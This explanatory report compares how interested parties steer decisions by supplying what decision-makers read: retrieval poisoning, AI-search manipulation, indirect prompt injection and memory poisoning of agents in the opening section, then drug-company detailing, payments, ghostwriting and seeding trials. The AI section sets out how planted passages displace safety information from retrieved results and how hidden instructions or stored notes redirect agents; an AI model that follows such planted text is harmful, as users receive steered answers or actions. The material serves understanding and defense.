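# Influence over AI decisions through the documents and inputs they consume

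## How can a decision be steered through what the decision-maker reads?

People and AI systems both base decisions on what they read, so whoever supplies the reading has some influence over the decision. A drug company that wants more prescriptions can send a sales representative to a clinic with a brochure. A restaurant owner who wants AI assistants to recommend the restaurant can praise it in a forum thread that the assistants are likely to fetch. Both are interested parties, meaning people, firms or states that gain if a decision goes one way. They supply planted content, which is text that someone places where a decision-maker will read it, in order to steer the decision. Planted content can be false or entirely true.

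### A doctor and an AI system choose a drug

For *Physicians' information-seeking, appraising, and clinical decision-making practices for drug prescriptions*, Nath, Meyer and Templier (2025) interviewed 11 physicians about decisions such as whether to try a newer sleeping pill when a patient's current one has stopped working. The physicians often first heard of a new drug from a company's sales representative or at a conference. With the patient in the room, they used quick sources: UpToDate (a subscription reference work that summarizes the evidence), the website Medscape, the manufacturer's product monograph, a company handout, or a pharmacist who could answer an instant message. In their own time, they read trial reports, asked senior colleagues, and went to seminars and company-sponsored dinners. Most relied on sources that other experts had already checked, and only a few weighed new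 evidence themselves.

Larger surveys have found similar results. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) asked 509 US physicians what influences their use of a new drug or device. Of these, 88 percent said that trial data in journals had a substantial influence, and 76 percent said the same of approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Only 33 percent said that sales representatives had no influence. These answers are self-reported, so they are better evidence of what doctors read and hear than of what affected their prescribing.

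An AI system that gets the same question also reads before it answers. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, draws on US government material and on licensed content from publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane, according to *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026). Advertising keeps the service free for clinicians. Its sources can also change without the doctor doing anything. When Martyniuk and McNeil ran one question about cervical screening twice, a month apart, the first answer had 13 references and the second had 23. A general-purpose assistant reads from the open web instead, where a search for a sleeping pill may return the manufacturer's page, a news story and several forum posts.

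Human decision-makers increasingly use AI to do some of their reading. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81 percent of surveyed doctors used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. Summarizing medical research was among the most common uses. A doctor who uses AI this way reads a summary of documents that a machine chose.

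### How a machine chooses its documents

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), whose system drew on Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words each.

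Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the procedure in a plain form. The system holds a collection of texts, and a user asks a question. A component called the retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, an embedding, which roughly captures its meaning. Every text in the collection has an embedding too. The retriever then gives each text a similarity score:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

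Here Q is the question, T is a text, f and g are the programs that produce the two embeddings, and Sim measures how close the embeddings are, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever ranks the texts by score and keeps the k highest, called the top k. The model receives the question and those k texts and writes its answer, so a text ranked k + 1 or lower has no effect on the answer.

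*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps that working systems usually add. First, the systems cut long documents into chunks and score each chunk instead of the whole document. Then, after the initial search, a slower model called a reranker compares the question more closely with each chunk the search returned and passes on only the best few. A planted document can therefore rank high in the initial search and still be dropped before it reaches the model that answers the question.

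This example, with invented scores, shows why the ranking matters. The question is whether a 70-year-old with insomnia should take drug A or drug B, and k is three. The collection holds four passages, and someone then plants a fifth.

| Passage | Score | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline that recommends drug A first | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Trial that found A and B about equally effective | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
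| Safety notice about falls in older people who take B | 0.74 | 3 | 4 (left out) |
| History of sleeping pills | 0.51 | 4 (left out) | 5 (left out) |
| Planted post saying that many specialists now prefer B | 0.88 | absent | 1 |

The planted post puts a claim in favor of drug B in front of the model and pushes out the safety notice. Even if the model gives the post no weight, it answers without having seen the warning. The post did not need to rank first, since any score above 0.74 would have displaced the notice. Three posts that each scored above 0.82 would have replaced everything the model read. A larger k would have kept the notice in this case, but it would also have left more places for planted posts to fill.

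### From a single lookup to an agent that acts

In the simplest RAG systems, the collection is fixed and few people can write to it. Consumer AI search services, such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search, lack that protection because they search the web, where anyone who can publish a page can try to get it into the collection. They return a written answer with citations. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the service rewrites the user's question into search terms, a web search returns candidate pages, a reranker scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes the answer. Users once judged the sites from a list of links, but now they see the finished answer first.

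Deep-research agents run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. STORM, an open-source example, questions its material from several perspectives over several turns, saves its findings as notes, builds an outline and writes from that. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that outsiders can't know the search terms in advance, because the agent generates them as it works. Running many searches protects against a single planted page less than one might expect, because the searches often lead back to the same few public threads, and a claim that enters the notes early can still appear in the final report.

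Other agents use tools to take actions such as buying goods, sending email or editing files, so a bad document affects what they do as well as what they write. These agents also read many legitimate documents written by parties with a stake in the decision. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that sellers control the descriptions of their own products. A shopping agent comparing mattresses, for example, has to read what mattress companies write about their products. Planted text can also influence an earlier step, the agent's choice of tool.

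Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from past sessions that the system later adds to the model's input. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that the model receives these notes as trusted context, so a planted note affects every later request that recalls it, for as long as the note remains. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) catalogs several ways outside text can reach the store. A web page may include a command to remember something, or state a plausible fact of the kind the agent is supposed to keep. It may also repeat a claim in many wordings, so that the software that condenses a session into notes treats the claim as important. The page may no longer be in view when the note affects a request.

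### Three routes to the decision

An interested party can work on getting its content read, on getting its claims believed, or on slipping in an instruction.

The difference between being read and being believed is familiar from medicine. One family doctor told Nath and colleagues that she looked at the box of a new sleeping drug left by a sales representative, put it down and went on prescribing her usual drugs. She added the new drug to her options only after a psychiatrist compared it with the older ones in an online lecture. A language model "believes" a claim only in the sense that it repeats the claim in its answer or acts on it. Zou and colleagues draw a similar distinction for RAG, where a planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the planter's chosen answer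 when the text is in its context.

Planted instructions are the one method of influence with no good parallel in medicine. A doctor who reads "prescribe this drug to every patient" in a leaflet knows that the leaflet has no authority to give orders. This distinction is harder for a language model to make because its instructions and its evidence arrive in the same form. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, the software joined the retrieved passage to the user's input and gave the model one continuous text. In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker still has to get the instructions to the model, but doesn't have to supply any argument or evidence.

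A claim can work like an instruction. The sentence "the user prefers brand X" is phrased as a fact, but once it is stored in an agent's memory, it works much like a standing instruction to choose that brand.

### The product rule

Being read and being believed combine by multiplication. Zhang and colleagues record separately whether the agent's own searches bring back the planted text (exposure, E), whether the report cites the page that carries it (citation), and whether the report names the promoted thing (mention, M). The chance of a mention is then

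P(M) = P(E) × P(M given E)

In one experiment, researchers added about 13 words of praise for an invented product or business to the search result for a single page that kept turning up, and ran a research agent called Co-STORM on a range of questions. The altered result came back in 60.6 percent of runs, and 50.6 percent of those runs produced a report that named the invented product or business. The name therefore appeared in 30.7 percent of all runs.

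The overall chance of a mention equals the retrieval rate times the mention rate after retrieval only if the agent never names the thing without seeing the planted text. That held in every run here because the promoted things were invented. But suppose answers name a real brand 10 percent of the time without any planted page. Its maker then plants a page that systems retrieve half the time, and 40 percent of the answers that follow a retrieval name the brand. The overall rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25 percent, so the page has added 15 percentage points, not the 20 given by multiplying the two rates. Any measurement on a real product therefore needs a count of how often the name came up before the page was planted.

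Doubling the chance that the system reads a planted text helps an interested party as much as doubling the chance that the system, having read it, mentions what it promotes. A defender can reduce either chance. Raising one can also lower the other. In an extreme case described by Zou and colleagues, a planted text that only copies the question would match the retriever's search very well but might not affect the answer. Citations should be counted separately from mentions, because an answer can cite the planted page without naming what the page promotes.

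### False, selected, and trained in

Some planted content is plainly false. Zou and colleagues use the example of a text that makes a system name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI. Much commercial influence relies instead on selective information that may be true. An ophthalmologist told Nath and colleagues that sales representatives "will say everything positive about it". Those positive claims may well be accurate, but the doctor doesn't hear the rest. In the example of the two sleeping pills, the planted post could also be true, if many specialists do prefer drug B, but the safety notice would still have dropped out of the top three. A line-by-line fact-check of the resulting answer might find no error.

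Influence can enter an AI system through its training or through the documents it looks up. Lewis and colleagues call what the model stores in its weights during training "parametric memory", and they tested how much the documents matter separately from it. They gave the same trained model a copy of Wikipedia from either December 2016 or December 2018 and asked who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. With the matching copy, the model was right 70 percent of the time for the 2016 leaders and 68 percent for the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, it was right 12 and 4 percent of the time. Changing the documents changed the answers without any retraining. Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that the document collection is "human-writable", since an editor can update it, but this also lets an interested party alter it.

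Tampering with training data changes the model itself and requires access to the material a developer uses to build it. Planting a document requires only access to the collection that the system searches, as *TRIS* (2026) notes. The two attacks are therefore separate subjects, except where they cannot be distinguished in an experiment.

That difficulty arises mostly with commercial services, which outsiders can observe only through their answers. A forum post that an AI search service retrieves today may also end up in the training data of next year's model. Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem by inventing concepts and planting distinctive phrases in their posts about them. Before publishing the posts, they asked ten AI search services about each concept and went ahead only if none gave a substantive answer. When the phrases turned up in answers within days, the posts were the only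 likely source. In a study of a real brand, the model may have picked up the name in training years before, and a rise in mentions could come from the new pages, a new version of the model, or both.

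## Do visits, meals and payments from drug companies change what doctors prescribe?

Drug companies in the United States spent more than $27 billion on marketing in 2012 and aimed about 85 percent of it at doctors, according to figures cited in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020). The largest part went to face-to-face promotion, mostly visits by sales representatives, called detailing. Representatives often bring lunch. Since August 2013, companies have had to report such gifts to a federal database, Open Payments, where more than 95 percent of the entries are for food and the median entry is about $10.

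It is hard to tell whether a $10 lunch changes what a doctor prescribes, because the doctor would have written some of the prescriptions for the company's drug anyway. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a new web page caused a rise in mentions of a well-known brand.

### Why a correlation proves little here

Doctors who receive payments prescribe more of the paying company's drugs. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. Of these analyses, 89 found a positive association, and no study found only null results. But they judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias.

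The main difficulty in measuring the effect of payments is that companies track what individual doctors prescribe and send their representatives to the high-volume ones. In the Medicare data that Carey, Lieber and Miller used, doctors who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9 percent more, measured by spending, than doctors who never received one. Comparing the two groups would show a gap even if the payments had no effect. Many studies also found that doctors who received larger payments prescribed more, but targeting could also explain this, since companies have good reason to spend the most on doctors who already prescribe the most.

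*Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much targeting can matter in cancer care. The study looked at Medicare patients in four situations where guidelines advised against a drug or a cheaper equivalent existed. It first compared patients whose oncologist had received a payment from the drug's maker in the past year with patients whose oncologist had not. It then compared each oncologist's patients at times with and without a recent payment, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between doctors.

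| Drug and use | Difference between doctors (percentage points) | Difference within the same doctor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, in prostate cancer that still responds to hormone therapy | +17.5 | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| White-cell boosters with chemotherapy that carries a low risk of fever from a low white-cell count | +5.8 | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel instead of the cheaper paclitaxel | +7.6 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
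| A branded drug when a generic or near-copy existed | −4.6 | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

The denosumab gap shrank by more than half in the second comparison, and two of the four associations were no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimates in the second column may be too low, though. If years of sponsored lunches have already led an oncologist to prescribe a drug regularly, one more lunch changes nothing, and the method attributes the habit to the doctor rather than to the lunches. The denosumab estimate also comes from a minority of the doctors, because at least half had only one patient in the group and so provided no comparison.

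### When hospitals restricted sales visits

A better test needs doctors whose contact with drug company representatives changed for reasons unrelated to their own prescribing. Between 2006 and 2012, a number of academic medical centers (hospitals tied to medical schools) made such a test possible by restricting detailing (sales visits from representatives). *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017) describes a study of 19 of these centers in five states, led by Ian Larkin and George Loewenstein.

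The team used a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (change at the restricting centers) − (change among similar doctors elsewhere)

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a new generic or a safety scare. The restricted group had 2,126 doctors and the comparison group had 24,593, matched on traits such as age, specialty and earlier prescribing. Before the restrictions, the average drug promoted through visits had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions lowered that share by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a fall of 8.7 percent. The average share for drugs that companies did not promote through visits rose 0.84 points from 14.2 percent, and more than 95 percent of these drugs were generics, according to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing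 Patterns* (2017).

The change was statistically significant at only 9 of the 19 centers, but the average center contributed about 110 doctors, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Of the 11 centers that limited gifts, limited access to their buildings and set up enforcement, 8 saw a significant change, compared with only 1 of the other 8 centers. Weaker policies may have left the visits much as they were.

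The centers chose their own policies, however, and a hospital that became strict about salespeople may have begun to encourage generics in other ways at the same time. The study's design can't separate the effects of the two. Larkin told Rea that the study "cannot definitively prove a causal link", though he considered the evidence about as strong as one could get without a randomized trial.

### Before and after a payment

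Carey, Lieber and Miller ran an event study of 574 drugs. They tracked doctors' prescribing of a drug in the months before and after their first recorded payment for it, using each doctor's earlier prescribing as the baseline, and compared them with doctors who received no payment for that drug. They found no rise in prescribing before the payment, which should have appeared if companies were simply picking doctors whose use of the drug was already increasing.

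Prescribing began to rise in the month of the payment. Over the following year, spending on the promoted drug was 7.6 percent higher, but the number of patients taking it rose only 1.8 percent, because the effect came mainly from expensive drugs. Prescribing had returned to its old level by about a year after the payment. Payments of $20 or less had nearly the same effect as the full set, which is unsurprising because about 80 percent of all payments are that small. These results reflect the start of a relationship more than the effect of one lunch, since the average doctor received 2.8 payments for the drug within twelve months. The three economists put the extra revenue at $3,051 per doctor for $596 in marketing costs, a calculation they call speculative.

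Other methods give larger effects. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) studied cardiologists who prescribed Lipitor and Crestor, two branded statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), in 2011 and 2012. Representatives visit a whole area in one trip, so a strict policy at an academic center also reduces how many meals reach independent doctors nearby. This spillover let them compare doctors whose exposure to meals differed for reasons the doctors had not chosen. They estimate that receiving meals from a company raised prescribing of its statin by 34 percent for the average doctor. Meals had no detectable effect on the least responsive doctors, and companies directed their meals toward the responsive ones. The estimated average was 73 percent in an earlier version of the analysis, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

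The 7.6 and 34 percent estimates differ partly because Grennan and colleagues estimate the effect of having any relationship with the company, including what built up over earlier years, while an event study measures only what changes when recorded payments begin. The estimates also cover different drugs and years. All three designs show that promotion increases prescribing, but they don't support a single estimate of how much.

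### The defense of detailing as education

The industry says marketing lets companies "inform healthcare professionals about the benefits and risks of our products" (quoted in Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010, *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*). If that is right, a rise in prescribing after a visit doesn't by itself show harm, because the doctor may have learned about a useful drug and used it. Visits should then be judged by whether patients received better treatment.

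The statin study is the best evidence in defense of the payments. Doctors prescribe statins to fewer people than guidelines recommend. Grennan and colleagues used clinical trial results to estimate the size of that shortfall and concluded that the payments had left patients better off. The benefit was expensive, because the branded statins cost around seven times as much as generics and many of the extra prescriptions replaced a generic. The conclusion also depends on the shortfall, because in the same model the payments made patients worse off if doctors were already prescribing about the right amount.

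Research on new drugs gives some further evidence that visits from drug companies affect prescribing. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* (2021), a systematic review, found that places with restrictions on detailing (sales visits to doctors) adopted new medicines later and used them less. In an editorial on the Larkin study, reported by Psychiatric News, Colette DeJong and R. Adams Dudley warned that cutting off representatives without replacing the education they provide carries risks. However, slower adoption harms patients only when the new drug is better than the existing options.

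Carey, Lieber and Miller looked for harm directly and did not find it. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had taken payments from the makers moved patients to the generic as quickly as other doctors did. In three drug classes, the average effectiveness of what doctors prescribed stayed flat after a payment, and the estimates rule out more than a tiny decline. The first test is limited because companies had sharply cut their payments for these drugs by the time the generics arrived, and because pharmacists can often substitute a generic themselves. The second test measured only average effectiveness, so it doesn't show whether each patient got the right drug. It also found no sign that visits taught doctors to choose better drugs, which should have raised effectiveness.

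Other findings are harder to explain as education. Mitchell and colleagues found that oncologists used more denosumab after payments, although guidelines advise against it and well-informed doctors should use less. *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2022) found that payments for anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) increased prescriptions both to suitable patients and to patients with a medical reason to avoid them. Spurling and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, many of them weak, and found that, with one exception, company information was associated with worse prescribing or no detectable difference in quality. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) linked industry contact to more prescribing of, or spending on, opioids and other pain drugs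 in 38 of 44 comparisons, although unmeasured differences between doctors may have affected these results.

In *Nothing for Something*, Carey, Daly and Li (2024) used an event study of cancer drugs administered by doctors to test whether payments from drug companies help patients live longer. Spending on the promoted drug rose 4 percent in the year after a payment, but the doctors' patients did not live detectably longer. The estimates rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points. After a payment, doctors also began treating patients whose outlook was better, which should have lowered the death rate by itself.

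Carey, Daly and Li compare that limit with the fall of about 2 points they would expect from the newer immunotherapies that accounted for most of the payments. That expected fall is too large, because the mortality rate covers all of a doctor's cancer-drug patients, and their number grew by only 6.3 percent after a payment. If mortality fell by 2 points in a group the size of that increase, the overall rate would fall by about 0.12 points, far less than the study could detect. The result counts against a large benefit across a doctor's practice, but some patients whose treatment changed may still have benefited.

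### Lunch or information?

During a sales visit, a doctor gets a free meal from someone she may come to like. She also hears about a drug and has its name in mind that afternoon. An AI system that reads documents has no clear counterpart to goodwill toward a representative, but it can be given a steady supply of one-sided material. How much of the medical evidence applies to AI depends on which of these influences changes what doctors prescribe, and the studies only partly separate them.

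The best hint that gifts themselves matter comes from Rea's account of the Larkin study. None of the 19 centers barred representatives completely, and the most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Prescribing changed even though representatives could still give sales talks. But fewer doctors may attend a talk without lunch, so a ban on meals probably also reduces how much information reaches them. The results from Spurling and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. Promotion that doctors took part in, such as visits and meetings, was more strongly linked to prescribing (an odds ratio of 2.34) than advertisements and mail were (1.24, not distinguishable from no effect). This could be because a visitor can build a friendship, or because a visitor is harder to ignore than a leaflet.

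Mitchell and colleagues suggest that small meals may have little effect themselves and mainly indicate which doctors heard the company's account. An oncologist at a sponsored dinner might learn that regulators approved denosumab for a broad range of solid tumors without hearing that drugs of its kind had shown no benefit in this group of prostate patients.

Agha and Zeltzer provide stronger evidence that payments change prescribing through information. Payments raised anticoagulant prescriptions by 23 percent over three years, and a quarter of that increase came from colleagues of the paid doctors. Since these colleagues weren't the ones paid, the change in their prescribing is easier to explain by trust in a colleague than by gratitude to the company. Similarly, the family doctor interviewed by Nath and colleagues started prescribing a sleeping pill only after a psychiatrist had discussed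 it.

Visits without a sales motive also change prescribing. In academic detailing, trained educators with no product to sell visit clinicians to discuss the evidence. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, a review of 36 of the sounder studies, found a significant improvement in 36 of 67 prescribing outcomes, with a median change of 4 percentage points. Visits alone improved 10 of 29 outcomes, a smaller share than visits combined with another measure. In two randomized trials in Spurling and colleagues' review, drug company representatives delivered a message shaped by a health authority or a university. Neither trial changed prescribing, though one involved only a single visit to each of about 40 doctors. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to hear the same sales talk with and without a meal, so they can't separate the effect of the talk from the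 effect of the meal.

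## How do ghostwritten studies and sponsored guidelines shape the evidence itself?

Doctors can refuse to see sales representatives, but they need journals and guidelines to practice. Most doctors say that trial data in journals influence their choice of drugs, so companies have good reason to supply the journal articles as well. In ghostwriting, a company writes a scholarly article, or pays someone else to write it, and outside academics appear as its authors. Because the article carries a professor's name, readers have no reason to discount it as they would a brochure.

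### How Wyeth planned its articles

The fullest record of the practice concerns Wyeth, which sold the menopause drugs Premarin (estrogen) and Prempro (estrogen with a second hormone, a progestin). More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued over breast cancer in women who took Prempro, and the litigation made about 1,500 internal documents public. Fugh-Berman (2010) used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to reconstruct how Wyeth worked with DesignWrite, a firm that planned and wrote medical publications for drug companies. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, but the article quotes the documents at length and readers can check them.

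The work started from a marketing message. DesignWrite's papers advised planners to "Identify data gaps" and "Fill the gap with review papers". A review article suits this purpose because it summarizes other people's studies, so it needs no new data and lets the writer choose what to emphasize. One message proposed at a planning meeting in 2000 was that progestins might not be to blame for breast cancer in women taking hormones. The meeting's notes already suggested an academic as a possible author.

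DesignWrite then gave its ghostwriter a list of points to make, including reasons why progestins "may not be responsible" for the cancers. Under the usual procedure, DesignWrite wrote a first draft, Wyeth commented on it, and the academic received a second draft that Wyeth had approved. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft. DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article, and later $25,000. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics received money for signing.

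Some academics signed what they received, while others resisted. One asked whether she would be more of an "editor" than a writer, then complained that the outline contained "many factual errors" and agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made the many changes she requested. Another tried unsuccessfully to have the ghostwriter credited as a coauthor. DesignWrite generally accepted revisions that did not change the marketing message.

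DesignWrite then helped submit the paper to a journal, and its writers answered the peer reviewers. When one reviewer questioned a sentence saying that no definitive causal link existed between estrogen and breast cancer, the writers replied that the suggested revision was unjustified. The progestin paper came out in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* in 2003 and described the epidemiological results as "inconsistent". The year before, a large randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, had shown that the hormones raised the risk of breast cancer.

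Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for a journal supplement on hormones and breast health. The money covered a meeting of experts, the publication and its accreditation as continuing education for doctors. DesignWrite drafted the articles from the speakers' slides. The journal sent the supplement to 128,000 physicians, at a cost to Wyeth of about $3.20 each. Judging by the text, the correct answer to one question on the accompanying test was that hormone use was associated with lower overall mortality. The supplement disclosed a grant from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite.

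Sales representatives could hand out copies of such articles. US law forbids companies from promoting drugs for unapproved uses, but the Food and Drug Administration does not treat a journal article as promotion. DesignWrite could therefore suggest in its articles that hormones might prevent Alzheimer's disease or wrinkles, which Wyeth could not lawfully do in a brochure.

Ghostwriters have also worked on reports of clinical trials, where they can misstate the results. Lacasse and Leo (2010), in *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*, describe Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The published article called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective", but data released through legal proceedings showed harm and no benefit on any of the eight outcomes named in the trial's protocol. Ghostwriters also worked on articles about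 rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that Merck later withdrew because of its heart risks. When Lacasse and Leo checked the published policies of 50 leading US academic medical centers in 2009, only 10 explicitly banned ghostwriting, and 26 had no published policy on authorship.

Nobody knows how common ghostwriting is. Gagnon and Dong (2023), in *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, found 37 papers based on drug companies' internal records, of which 19 described ghostwriting or publication planning. Almost all the records came from legal proceedings and concerned only a handful of products. Drugs that end up in court are not a random sample, so the 19 papers show that several companies used these practices, but not how common they are across the industry.

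### Trials designed to recruit prescribers

A seeding trial is a clinical trial that a company runs mainly to get doctors to use a drug. A study that needs 600 patients could enroll 30 at each of 20 hospitals. If the company instead signs up 300 doctors who enroll two patients each, the study has the same number of patients, but many more doctors have prescribed the drug. The company may choose those doctors because they prescribe a lot, with little regard for their research experience.

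Internal documents showed that two drug companies ran clinical trials to encourage doctors to prescribe their drugs. This was the main aim of Merck's ADVANTAGE trial of rofecoxib, which ran from 1999 to 2001. Parke-Davis ran the STEPS trial of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, from 1996 to 1998, partly to encourage prescribing for conditions such as nerve pain and bipolar disorder, for which it was not approved. The patients had signed consent forms believing they were contributing to medical knowledge.

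Kang, in *Clinical Trials Were Used as Marketing Ploys for Gabapentin and Other Drugs* (2026), estimates how often trials are used as marketing. Kang's team screened nearly 34,400 industry-funded trials that had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov between 1998 and 2024 for warning signs such as few patients per site and little independent oversight. They flagged 204 trials, or 0.59 percent. The share ranged from 0.15 percent in osteoarthritis to 0.98 percent in rheumatoid arthritis.

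The true rate could be higher, because the screen catches only the most recognizable cases and many trials produce useful data while also promoting a drug. It could also be lower, since a trial may have few patients per site because patients are hard to enroll, and the team looked only at seven fields where researchers had already documented seeding trials. Kang treats the flags as reasons to look more closely and says that proving intent requires the sponsor's internal documents.

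Using a broader definition, Barbour and colleagues (2016) judged in *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design* that 21 percent of the drug trials they examined in leading journals had features of marketing. Matheson (2017), in *Marketing trials, marketing tricks*, objects to sorting trials into marketing and science, because an ordinary company trial also produces data for advertising and builds relationships with influential doctors. On that view, the 0.59 percent figure counts only trials at one extreme of a spectrum, and the 21 percent figure covers much more of it.

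### Why sponsored trials favor the sponsor

A company can also influence the evidence through trials that are properly conducted and honestly signed. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that, of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018, 68 percent had industry funding and 47 percent involved industry analysts, and that the sponsored trials typically favored the sponsor. Researchers call this tendency sponsorship bias. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favorable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37).

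The choice of comparison partly explains how this can happen. It is easier to show that a new drug works better than a placebo than to show that it works better than the best existing treatment. *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics* (Seidler, Hunter and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,433 trials registered in Australia and New Zealand in 2017. Among those with industry involvement, 40 percent compared the treatment with another active treatment, a smaller share than among the rest. Even if every number in a placebo-controlled trial is right, a doctor may be unable to tell from it whether the new drug works better than the old one.

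Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Companies pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, and regulators often want a placebo comparison. Lundh and colleagues did not find that industry trials were generally less rigorous by the usual checks. This suggests that the gap comes from what companies choose to test and publish, which a reader who checks only the methods may miss.

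### The glyphosate review

A case from outside medicine shows how long a ghostwritten paper can stay in use. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* which concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate-based weed killer, "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use. None of the three worked for Monsanto. In the acknowledgments, they thanked Monsanto scientists for their support.

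In 2017, a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an executive whom KQED identified as William Heydens proposed producing a new paper cheaply by "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names". According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), the email added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. In other emails, employees praised one another for their work on the manuscript, including the writing.

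The disclosure had little effect on how people used the review. Alexander Kaurov, who studies scientific discourse, and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes traced the review through the scientific literature, government documents and Wikipedia's editing history, and summarized their findings in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review was in the top 0.1 percent of academic works on glyphosate by citations, and the vast majority of papers that cited it did not mention its origins. Documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Health New Zealand cited it without a caveat even after 2017. A 2011 Canadian Forest Service publication, written before outsiders could have known the review's origins, used it to answer a question about cancer and recommended such reviews as the most credible sources.

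Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept removing it. The senior editors defended the citation by arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published the paper and never retracted it. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that Wikipedia ranks high in Google searches and is in the training data of many AI models. A person or machine that looked up the question there found a peer-reviewed source with three academic authors, and nothing to show who had drafted it.

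Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the paper in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, a co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint he had received about it. He retracted the paper that November, citing the apparent role of Monsanto employees as uncredited co-writers and the authors' reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for their conclusion about cancer, although other studies existed. The authors may also have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto, according to a passage of the retraction notice quoted by the nutrition scholar Nestle (2025).

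Monsanto denied that its employees wrote the paper. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says in a statement quoted by Undark (2026) that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgments disclosed it properly. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its policy against signing ghostwritten papers. The emails are hard to reconcile with Bayer's account, since a Monsanto executive described an arrangement in which Monsanto wrote and the academics signed.

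In July 2026, 66 signatories called for the journal to reverse its decision. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that van den Berg identified no fraud or scientific error. They add that the original paper disclosed the limits on its access to unpublished data, and that independent panels that later saw all the data reached similar conclusions. They consider it censorship to retract a paper that has no scientific flaw.

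Many of the signatories are university toxicologists. Five list the consulting firm Exponent as a current or former employer, and two list Dow Chemical. Another signatory, Helmut Greim, is an author of one of two more glyphosate papers that their publisher is now investigating over ghostwriting claims, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Both papers' authors deny the claims. These ties are relevant, but they don't show that the signatories' argument is wrong.

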